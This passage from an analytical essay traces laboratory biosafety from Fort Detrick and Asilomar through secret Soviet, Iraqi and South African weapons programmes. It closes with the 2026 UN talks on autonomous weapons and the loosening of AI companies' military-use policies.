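Wedum also moved authority away from laboratory directors. Safety specialists wrote the rules for the whole site, and each laboratory building had a safety officer who attended monthly meetings. In 1950 the division banned drawing liquids into glass pipettes by mouth, but some scientists still did it in the 1960s.

The division also investigated accidents. *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, by Barbeito and Kruse, who both worked in Detrick's safety programme, describes how someone dropped glass culture dishes and five people caught tularaemia, three of them without symptoms. The safety staff re-enacted the accident with a harmless bacterium and recovered it 70 feet down a hallway. They also found that spraying the broken dishes with disinfectant threw more bacteria into the air. Detrick switched to plastic dishes, which released fewer bacteria when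 they fell, and staff began to cover spills with soaked towels.

Such investigations depend on people admitting to accidents. In a 1959 survey, only 49 per cent of Detrick's laboratory workers said their supervisor always encouraged them to report minor accidents. The division rewrote its reporting procedure twice in the late 1950s before settling on one that stressed there would be no retaliation. The survey is better evidence than the assurance Wedum's deputy gave colleagues in 1957, that staff cooperated fully and knew nobody would punish them for a report. Detrick's safety culture was therefore mixed, even though it had the best safety equipment in microbiology.

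### What the system achieved

During the weapons programme, Detrick recorded 456 laboratory infections. Two people died of inhaled anthrax, in 1951 and 1958, and one of viral encephalitis in 1964. Alison Young's *Pandora's Gamble* (2023) reports that some survivors had chronic infections or went onto permanent disability.

The cabinets did not reduce infections quickly. Infections peaked during the Korean War, when the programme was expanding, and stayed at about the same level for the rest of the decade. Early in 1960 Wedum complained that the number had not fallen for six years. It began to fall in the 1960s, when Detrick had enough sealed cabinets to separate its staff from the most dangerous organisms.

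Cost explains much of the delay. Even a simple cabinet cost $1,000 to $3,000 in 1961, when the average American microbiologist earned about $7,000 a year. Wedum accepted that putting sealed cabinets everywhere would take money from research.

Vaccines may also have helped reduce illness. At a conference in September 1960, Detrick's safety staff reported a significant fall in illness and attributed it to better experimental vaccines. Their report is hard to reconcile with Wedum's complaint a few months earlier, unless the two were comparing different years. The role of vaccines matters for other laboratories because a university could buy Detrick's cabinets but could not easily get its experimental vaccines.

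The weapons programme also worked against safety. Its scientists were trying to make germs more infectious, and Wedum warned that if they succeeded, the existing rate of infection would force some projects to stop. Secrecy made it harder to report infections honestly. When a Detrick worker caught plague in 1959, officials delayed the legally required report to the World Health Organization because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting the United States.

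### From secret meetings to a profession

On 18 April 1955, 14 people from the army's three biological weapons sites met at Detrick to compare safety problems. They needed secret clearances, and security officers checked their papers in advance. Wedum opened the meeting with a talk called "The Role of Safety in the Biological Warfare Effort". The meetings became regular, and from 1957 some sessions were open to safety staff from the Department of Agriculture's animal disease laboratories.

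In 1964 the organisers dropped classified papers, and by then the government was clearing many older safety studies for publication. The NIH, the University of Wisconsin and the CDC sent people for the first time. By 1966, according to the second part of Kruse and Barbeito's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, universities, hospitals and private companies were attending. The proposed universal biohazard symbol, which Dow Chemical had helped to develop, was also displayed at that year's meeting.

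Former Detrick scientists also spread the methods. Edwin Lennette, who had worked there briefly after the war, insisted on airlocks and sterilised ventilation for his new virus laboratory at Berkeley, over its architects' objections. In 1960 one of Wedum's colleagues, G. Briggs Phillips, reported on visits to 111 laboratories in 18 countries. He judged foreign practice below American standards, though he was not a neutral judge because he worked for the leading American programme.

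Civilian laboratories wanted the help because they had the same accidents. Robert Pike, a microbiologist at the University of Texas, collected reports of 3,921 laboratory infections, of which 64 per cent occurred in the United States and 164 were fatal. Known accidents accounted for only 18 per cent of the infections, which supports Wedum's view that workers often breathed in germs without noticing. The CDC found more than a hundred infections among its own staff between 1947 and 1973.

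New research and a new law increased the demand. In the mid-1960s the National Cancer Institute was preparing to search for viruses that cause human cancer, and it hired Wedum as a safety consultant while he was still at Detrick. Employers worried about compensation claims, and in 1970 Congress passed a general workplace safety law. Some safety specialists wanted to write standards for microbiology before the government did. Yale left safety to individual scientists until 1970, when a university committee took over.

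The main American rules came from this civilian side. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Wedum advised on them shortly before he died that June. In 1984 the CDC and the NIH published a manual that set four biosafety levels for all work with microbes. At the first level, scientists handle harmless organisms on an open bench, and at the fourth they use sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits to study deadly organisms that often have no treatment. That year the safety conferences also became a professional society, the American Biological Safety Association. Its first president, Everett Hanel, had spoken at the secret meeting of 1955.

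### What did the renunciation add?

The safety specialists held their thirteenth conference in October 1969, about six weeks before Nixon's announcement. They had been meeting without classified papers for five years, and the cancer institute already had a biohazard programme. Even if the army had kept its weapons, civilian laboratories would probably have gone on copying its safety cabinets.

The renunciation did free people and buildings for civilian work. Wedum left government and worked on safety for Litton Bionetics, a contractor in the cancer programme that had moved into Detrick. Building 550 at Detrick had held a line of sealed cabinets since 1954, and in January 1977 workers began refitting it for recombinant DNA research at the highest level of containment. Geneticists took over equipment that the army had designed for its germ programme. They could have built their own laboratory,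 but that would have taken longer.

The ban may also have hurt laboratory safety, because it shrank the organisation that had employed the largest group of safety researchers in microbiology. Civilian money seems to have made up for at least some of the loss, since a medical supplies company, Becton Dickinson, sponsored the 1974 conference.

It is hard to say how much the renunciation sped up the adoption of containment, because the workplace safety law, the search for cancer viruses and genetic engineering all arrived within a few years of it, and each would have increased demand for containment by itself. The BWC explains little, because its only safety provision requires states to take precautions when they destroy or convert their stocks. The weapons programme paid for the tools, and civilian laboratories adopted them because of their own infections and legal duties. The ban itself may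 have contributed anything from a negligible amount to a few years' head start.

### Why Asilomar left out weapons

The ban had a more visible effect on what scientists discussed when they talked about safety. In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to warn him about an experiment he was planning. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He first dismissed the warning and then gave up the experiment (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). In 1974 Berg and other scientists publicly called for a pause in some kinds of recombinant DNA work.

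About 150 people, most of them American scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments (Cobb, *Money and murder*, 2025). The organisers' statement, *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), proposed matching each kind of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment. The NIH guidelines of 1976 turned this approach into rules. Institutions that take NIH money must follow them, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies have also complied voluntarily. DuPont and Schering, for example, had adopted the guidelines as company practice by 1984, according to the third part of Kruse and Barbeito's history.

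The scientists had a practical reason to regulate themselves. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that if they were not careful, "there would be others who would step in", according to Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers (Michigan Public, 2025).

Many participants also worried about biological warfare, but the organisers kept it off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers feared an alarmist reaction and justified the decision by saying the BWC already covered the subject. This justification was weak, because the treaty would not come into force until the following month and had no inspectors.

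The organisers did not leave out biological weapons through ignorance, since one of them, David Baltimore, had helped to lead the 1969 protest against biological warfare research. Matthew Meselson, who knew more about the subject than almost any other American biologist, was absent, and Cobb thinks the discussion was poorer without him. The organisers might well have avoided the subject of weapons even without the treaty. Still, the treaty let them treat deliberate misuse as somebody else's responsibility, and the rules that followed dealt with accidents. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 did include biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025).

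### Did containment crowd out ethics?

Critics say Asilomar narrowed the debate in another way. Susan Wright, the historian who had opposed the army's defence research in the 1980s, later argued in *Molecular Politics* that containment served as a "black box" that let scientists set aside broad questions about whether to alter living things, and who should decide, and ask instead whether a safety cabinet could hold a particular strain of *E. coli*. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaigning group, similarly says the discussion was about means, not ends.

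There is some evidence that Berg preferred the narrower question. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do his experiment at all. According to the journalist John Lear, Berg would rather have discussed health hazards but had no chance to speak. Lear's book has errors, and he may have embellished the story, but other people at the time also saw issues beyond health hazards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates in Germany and the United States, finds that the public often connected recombinant DNA with older visions of redesigning human beings, although the researchers had quite different aims.

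The defence of containment is that it let scientists find out whether the experiments were dangerous. *Trust in Science* recounts that Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the meeting, asked how anyone could do that without running some of them. Under containment, scientists could start with strict rules, see what happened and then relax or tighten the rules. The NIH did relax many of its rules, and Imperiale and Casadevall believe the original fears were greatly overstated.

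Containment rules are a good answer to the worry about escaped bacteria. A meeting that had tried to settle the ethics of genetic engineering would probably have produced no rules. But a rule about safety cabinets doesn't help anyone decide whether an experiment is worth doing, and a weapons laboratory can follow it fully, as Detrick tried to do.

### Chemists had inspectors and still had accidents

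Chemistry is a good test of whether a weapons ban by itself makes laboratories safer. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to give the "highest priority" to people's safety when they carry it out, and the OPCW runs courses on handling chemicals safely. But OPCW inspectors look for weapons and seldom visit universities.

The accidents that changed academic chemistry had nothing to do with chemical weapons. In December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was handling a chemical that ignites in air when it spilled and set her clothes on fire. She was not wearing a laboratory coat and died of her burns 18 days later. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against her supervisor and the university's governing board, and resolved both cases without a trial.

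In January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated. His supervisors had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but he and a colleague made about a hundred times as much. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that normally investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2011 that nobody had made sure the students understood the limit, and that the university had missed the chance to learn from earlier incidents. The board had also gathered information on 120 accidents in university laboratories since 2001.

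The Department of Homeland Security funded the Texas Tech research for a defensive purpose, to help detect explosives. The board found that the department had set no safety requirements for the work. The CWC did not make the work safer either, because it covers toxic chemicals and the danger here was explosion.

In 2014 the National Research Council responded to such accidents with *Safe Science*, a report that urged universities to reward safe conduct and collect reports of near misses. Two years later a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm in an explosion at the University of Hawaii. The Chemical Safety Board and the National Research Council focused on supervision, training and incentives, and neither attributed the problem or its remedy to the CWC.

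The companies' record is harder to interpret. In 1988, while the Chemical Manufacturers Association was helping to negotiate the CWC, it also adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care. The industry probably supported both largely because Bhopal had damaged its reputation, so the spread of safety programmes alongside the weapons ban doesn't show that the ban produced them.

### What the measurements show

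Surveys and inspections suggest that equipment spreads faster than safe habits. In 1977 the CDC surveyed its bench microbiologists, and 99 per cent responded. They thought training needed strengthening, and most employees did not know the safety manual. Around the same time, an inspector at the University of North Carolina found that only 3 of 28 safety cabinets had been tested since their installation five years earlier, and that 64 per cent had leaks in one set of filters. In the 1980s a researcher explained the rules to 14 laboratory workers and then secretly watched them for six months. They complied for six to eight weeks, then gradually went back to eating in restricted areas and working without gloves.

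More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In a 2012 survey of about 2,400 scientists by *Nature* and its partners, 86 per cent thought their laboratories were safe places to work, although nearly half had been injured in one. Dominique Ménard and John Trant reviewed research on academic chemical safety in 2020. They cited surveys in which between 25 and 38 per cent of laboratory staff had been involved in an accident or injury that they had not reported to their supervisor. They also found that nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether attitudes were changing.

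Biology has better figures on outcomes, though they are still poor. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010) reports a significant fall in infections at USAMRIID, the army's defensive laboratory at Detrick, and at other high-containment laboratories, and links it to better buildings and practices. In 2024 Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of 309 laboratory infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Pike's total was far higher, but he also used questionnaires and private correspondence and covered a longer period.

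Defensive laboratories have had safety lapses despite good equipment. In 2019 the CDC halted research on dangerous pathogens at USAMRIID after finding biosafety failures, according to Williams in *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*. The army said no disease-causing material had turned up outside authorised areas. The institute had been working under the American renunciation for almost fifty years, and the problems concerned its biosafety, not its purpose. Infection counts are also an unreliable measure of safety culture, because a laboratory that encourages its staff to report every illness will record more infections than one where people keep quiet.

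## What happened to civilian science where the ban was secretly broken?

In 1977, while American geneticists were converting a former weapons building at Detrick to civilian research, some of the best Soviet geneticists were moving into weapons work. The Soviet Union had signed the BWC on 10 April 1972, after its leaders approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work went on inside Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian producer of medicines and other biological products.

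Most of what outsiders know about this comes from former Biopreparat staff. The arms control scholars Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed many of them for a history published in 2012, which each later summarised and added to. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that the official papers on the original decision are still secret and that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership had reached it. The interviews are therefore better evidence about life in the laboratories than about the government's motives. The witnesses also had some reason to present themselves as reluctant participants.

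### How weapons paid for genetics

The Soviet programme began in 1928. The Geneva Protocol, which bans only use, did not forbid it. By the late 1960s the programme was doing badly, and Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who later worked for Biopreparat, claimed that military commanders had considered closing it.

Soviet biology was in poor condition. For decades the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with the support of Stalin and then Khrushchev, had kept modern genetics out of teaching and research. His influence declined after 1964, but in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

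Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted to catch up with the West. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, said friends had told him of a letter, which he had not read, that Ovchinnikov sent to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new biology for weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal. But nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win the money, and several thought he had no personal interest in weapons.

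A top secret decree of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology, and the Soviet government set up Biopreparat two years later. A 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The military argument for biotechnology therefore seems to have helped civilian biology too, though nobody can say how much of the money reached open laboratories. The institute that Ovchinnikov directed is now named after him. Its current director has praised him for persuading the country's leaders to invest in "biosecurity", and has said that five institutes of the Academy of Sciences took part.

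American microbiologists had cut their tie to Detrick in 1968 partly because weapons work was becoming embarrassing. Ovchinnikov faced no such pressure, because his colleagues could not protest and the public did not know about the Soviet programme. He could also argue that the Americans would use genetic engineering for weapons despite their promises. KGB officers told Biopreparat's scientists that the United States still had an offensive programme, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation complained that its tour of Detrick had been superficial.

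American officials had given the Soviet Union false grounds for suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept passing messages that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons programme, as part of a deception the FBI and the army had begun in 1965. The White House learned of this in early 1971 and stopped it that year. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, concluded from his interviews that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision. The party documents he has seen do not mention the messages, but this is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971, because the documents date only from 1986 onwards.

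### Working for Biopreparat

The whole programme had 40 to 50 sites. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts the staff at about 65,000, of whom roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the Defence Ministry and 10,000 on diseases of crops and livestock. These numbers come partly from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who defected in 1992. Nobody has been able to check them against Soviet records.

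Many recruits did not know what they were joining. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik was offered his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and permission to hire 400 of the best scientists. He believed he was building a centre for basic research to compete with the West, and understood its real purpose only once it was running. Officially, the laboratory worked on vaccines and crop protection.

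Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of clearance. New staff studied a microbe without knowing why, and found it odd that they could not talk to people in the next laboratory. At the second level, officials told them their work would help defend the country against American germ weapons. They learned that the work was offensive only at the third level. One scientist vomited within minutes of learning this. Even senior researchers seldom knew everything their own institute was doing.

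Top scientists were paid well and had access to shops and holidays that other citizens did not. But they gave up much of what civilian researchers take for granted. Many lived in remote closed towns that did not appear on maps, and only the most trusted could travel abroad. Many objected to the work but believed they could not safely resign. They could not appeal to the press either, because censors read everything before publication.

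Some results did appear in journals. Scientists at the anti-plague institutes, a network of public health laboratories that also did secret defensive work, published part of their research without saying that it had a military use. Detrick's scientists had done much the same in the 1950s, but readers could at least see from the author addresses that they worked for the army. A foreign reader of a Biopreparat paper would have seen only the name of a civilian institute.

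Domaradskij insisted in his memoir that he and a colleague had made "strains, not weapons", according to Wendy Orent's *Return to Obolensk*. He had studied the genetics of plague and had never loaded a munition. His claim is hard to accept, because he knew the army wanted the strains for weapons. But this division of work made it easier for a scientist to think of himself as a researcher, and the secrecy rules did the same for everybody below him.

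The secret Soviet weapons programme probably harmed science. A roundtable from ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, summarises political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that secrecy, shortages and rigid planning led Soviet staff to follow approved procedures for their own sake and sometimes to fake results. Civilian biology also lost the scientists who joined the programme, because colleagues outside it could not repeat or criticise their experiments.

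### Did the ban cause the civilian disguise?

There is a good case that the ban pushed Soviet weapons work into civilian science. Before the 1970s the Soviet military did most of its biological weapons work in its own institutes. According to the overview *Nuclear blindness*, the main purpose of Biopreparat was to hide such work behind civilian companies. Zilinskas reports that the new programme was classified above nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. A state that had signed the BWC could not admit to having germ weapons, even to frighten an enemy, so it gained nothing by letting anyone see them.

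Soviet weapons programmes were secretive long before the treaty. In the 1930s the security police ran a germ laboratory in a former monastery, and in 1949 the army opened a germ production plant in Sverdlovsk that was officially an institute of military hygiene. The ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons, which no treaty forbade, was called the Ministry of Medium Machine Building and had its own closed towns. The isolation, travel limits and censorship would probably have existed even without the ban.

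The disguise also had practical uses. The army's microbiologists did not know genetics, and the young scientists who did were more likely to join a new research institute than a weapons plant. Factories that made veterinary and pharmaceutical products gave Biopreparat a plausible reason to own its equipment. The treaty therefore explains the civilian cover better than it explains the secrecy, and it does not explain Ovchinnikov's campaign or the army's interest in genetics.

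The BWC made civilian science an unusually effective disguise for a weapons program. It allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, so a vaccine institute was the natural place to hide such a program, and no inspectors could ask to look inside. The British draft of the treaty had included on-site checks and a ban on research for weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The ban may also have made cheating more attractive, because a country that kept germ weapons after its rivals had given theirs up would have a larger advantage.

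### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to fall ill with anthrax. Doctors confirmed the disease on 11 April. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But officials blamed infected meat, so inspectors burned meat from vehicles entering the city and police shot stray dogs. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

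Reports of an accident at a military laboratory reached the Western press within a year. American intelligence agencies concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology institute in the city. The Soviet news agency TASS answered in March 1980 with an article called "A Germ of Lying". In 1988 Soviet doctors told American scientists that there had been 96 cases and 64 deaths, and that all the deaths were from intestinal anthrax caught from meat.

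Matthew Meselson, who arranged the 1988 visit, had advised the CIA on the outbreak and had not been convinced by its explanation. According to the textbooks, people who breathed in anthrax fell ill within about a week, but new cases had appeared for six weeks, which suggested contaminated meat in people's refrigerators. An American physicist living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had also accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, on evidence that did not hold up.

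In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson said that he had only reported what the Russians told him and had been unfairly called a Soviet apologist. But Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report that he went further, calling the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax and telling a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He also kept asking for an on-site investigation, and when he finally got one, he published the results even though they proved him wrong.

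In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, publicly acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team arrived the next month and returned in 1993. They had to rebuild the case records from gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist married to Meselson, directed interviews with relatives and survivors to find out where each patient had been.

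They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked, and could place 60 of those 66 in a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five of the 60 lived and worked outside the strip but had begun army reserve classes on Monday 2 April at a base next to the compound. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month.

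This left little doubt about where the anthrax came from, but it didn't establish what the anthrax was for. The team estimated that the release had been very small, which was compatible with permitted defensive research. American specialists thought it must have been many times larger. Alibek supported them, saying that anthrax had been produced at the compound on an industrial scale. People from the programme later blamed maintenance staff for failing to replace a filter.

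The investigation also found that patients had fallen ill up to 43 days after exposure, while the earlier estimate for humans, based on very little data, was two to six days. Doctors elsewhere could have had this information in 1979, and it would have helped anyone deciding how long to treat people after an attack or accident. Secrecy kept it from civilian researchers for about 15 years and also misled the doctors in Sverdlovsk.

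An accident at a legal weapons laboratory might not have been reported honestly either, since American officials delayed reporting a plague case at Detrick in 1959. But the BWC gave the Soviet government a much stronger reason to lie, because admitting the accident would also have meant admitting a breach of the treaty. Meselson suspects that the lie began with a commander who did not want to tell Moscow what his institute had done. This is a guess, but if it is right, fear of superiors mattered as much as the treaty. The military continued production after the accident, moving it to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

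### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so the treaty did not fully bind it while it was building its weapons. Iraq's main production plant, Al Hakam, supposedly made animal feed. UN inspectors, who had far greater powers than any treaty gives, found that Iraq had imported much more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons, and the inspectors had Al Hakam destroyed the following year.

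Civilian work suffered directly in Iraq. A plant at Daura, near Baghdad, made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease in livestock until the government took it over for weapons work. Inspectors disabled its equipment in 1996, and farmers lost a domestic source of the vaccine. Smithson reasonably takes the Iraqi case as proof that biological inspections can succeed, although the inspectors were backed by Security Council sanctions and Iraq had just lost a war.

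South Africa became a full member of the BWC in 1975 and in 1981 began a secret programme, Project Coast, under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. Like the Soviet Union, it used a civilian cover, though on a far smaller scale. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories did the biological work and also took commercial contracts, while a second front company, Delta G Scientific, worked on chemicals. In 1998 scientists told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that Roodeplaat had researched a vaccine to reduce fertility, which the government could have given to black women without their knowledge. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

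South Africa helps to separate the effect of the ban from other reasons for disguise. No treaty then forbade it to possess chemical weapons, yet it hid its chemical work behind one company just as it hid its biological work behind another. It was under a UN arms embargo and wanted to buy equipment abroad, which may be enough to explain the disguise. The scientists at both companies had commercial careers on paper, and the public learned what some of them had done only after apartheid ended.

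### A chemist who spoke out

The Soviet Union also had a secret programme to develop a new group of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Much of the work took place at a chemical research institute in Moscow. The programme began in the 1970s, when possessing chemical weapons was legal, and continued while Soviet and then Russian diplomats were negotiating the CWC.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the institute, had to make sure that foreign spies could not detect its work from traces in the air and water outside. He published his first article about the programme in 1991. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a new agent while Russia was promising to disarm. The security service arrested Mirzayanov the next month, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1994 after scientists and politicians abroad protested. Andrei Zheleznyakov,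 a colleague who suffered lasting injuries in a laboratory accident in 1987, also spoke to journalists before he died.

By then Russia had signed the CWC, but the new agents were on none of its lists. The general purpose criterion still banned them as weapons. But because they were unlisted, laboratories did not have to declare them as they would other nerve agents, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for them. The gap drew wide attention in March 2018, when an agent of this type poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A woman who came into contact with it later died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

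In November 2019 the CWC's members agreed to add these agents to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, after one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. This was the first time that members had added chemicals to the lists. The change took effect in June 2020, almost 28 years after Mirzayanov's article in *Moscow News*. In both the biological and chemical programmes, the first detailed evidence of cheating or evasion came from scientists who left or defied their employers, and neither treaty protected them from the consequences.

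### Grants for former weapons scientists

Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. Over the next two years American and British leaders raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his government as many as 15 times, and he denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let Britain and the United States visit its military biological sites, but its negotiators obstructed the visits until talks stopped in 1996.

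Biopreparat's civilian institutes had lost most of their state funding and were much easier to reach. Western governments feared that unpaid scientists would sell their skills to other countries. In 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists of all kinds to do civilian research. By its own count, it had supported more than 70,000 people by about 2010, many of them nuclear and missile specialists. Separately, the American Cooperative Threat Reduction Program dismantled the Stepnogorsk plant and paid for better locks and alarms on collections of dangerous microbes. Vogel's *Pathogen Proliferation* describes this work as inherently difficult.

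Unlike the BWC, the grants gave foreigners a reason to visit the institutes and gave scientists work they could publish under their own names. Leitenberg says this access provided assurance that the Biopreparat and agricultural sites were doing legitimate civilian work, and that "virtually no proliferation" seems to have taken place. He cannot say how much proliferation would have occurred without the money.

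In a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, published in 2005, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber found that about 20 per cent would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less willing. People who win foreign grants may differ from those who do not, and many who would consider such a job might never take it. Still, Russian grants did not have the same effect, which suggests that contact with foreign colleagues mattered as well as income.

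The programme depended on Russia's consent. Russia announced its withdrawal from the centre in 2010 and left in 2015, and the headquarters moved to Kazakhstan. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, so the government again denies the weapons work of former weapons scientists who stayed in Russia. The grants also never gave foreigners access to the Defence Ministry's three main biological institutes, which Leitenberg reported were still closed to them in 2014.

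## Where do AI researchers and companies stand on military use?

AI researchers in the United States and Britain can refuse weapons work far more openly than Soviet biologists could. Since 2018 they have signed pledges and open letters against some military contracts, and in 2026 one company went to court after the US government punished it for limiting how the armed forces could use its product. But researchers cannot cite a treaty like the BWC, because no treaty yet bans any military use of AI by name.

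People who want to prohibit military AI may want different things. Governments could agree a treaty on particular weapons, such as those that choose their own targets, or ban all military use. A company could restrict what armies do with its products, and a researcher could refuse to take part. As of December 2026, most governments in the UN talks want a treaty on autonomous weapons or would accept one, but the United States and Russia do not. A ban on all military use has no comparable support, and the companies that once came close to banning it have moved away from that position.

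### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and five protocols on specific weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting possible terms. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

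That description covers a drone that finds and attacks a vehicle by itself. It would not cover software that plans supply routes or summarises intercepted messages, and probably not software that suggests targets to an officer who then decides. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions. If that is accurate, a treaty based on the experts' description would not restrict this kind of warfare.

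The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. A United Nations transcript shows them being praised for agreeing on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning they had not settled whether it would be binding. The CCW's review conference was due to take the next step in November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start them.

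*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his account is partisan, but it is the most detailed. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around every operative part of the proposal and suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

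The experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most other governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described the outcome to reporters as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

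Many states support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the exact number is hard to determine. The campaign Stop Killer Robots used the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while JURIST describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. A government that is open to negotiations may still reject the resulting treaty.

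The comparison with biological weapons makes the prospects for a treaty on autonomous weapons look poor. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons when diplomats finished the BWC, so it had little to give up by joining. Neither the United States nor Russia has made a similar decision about autonomous weapons, and both are developing them. Supporters could still write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997. It would bind only the countries that joined, but it would give engineers in those countries a definite rule.

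### How the companies' rules loosened

Two leading companies used to have rules that went further than any proposal under discussion in Geneva. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, and that June it published principles ruling out some applications, including surveillance that violated international norms, and weapons. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. OpenAI's usage policy was stricter on paper, because it prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as "weapons development".

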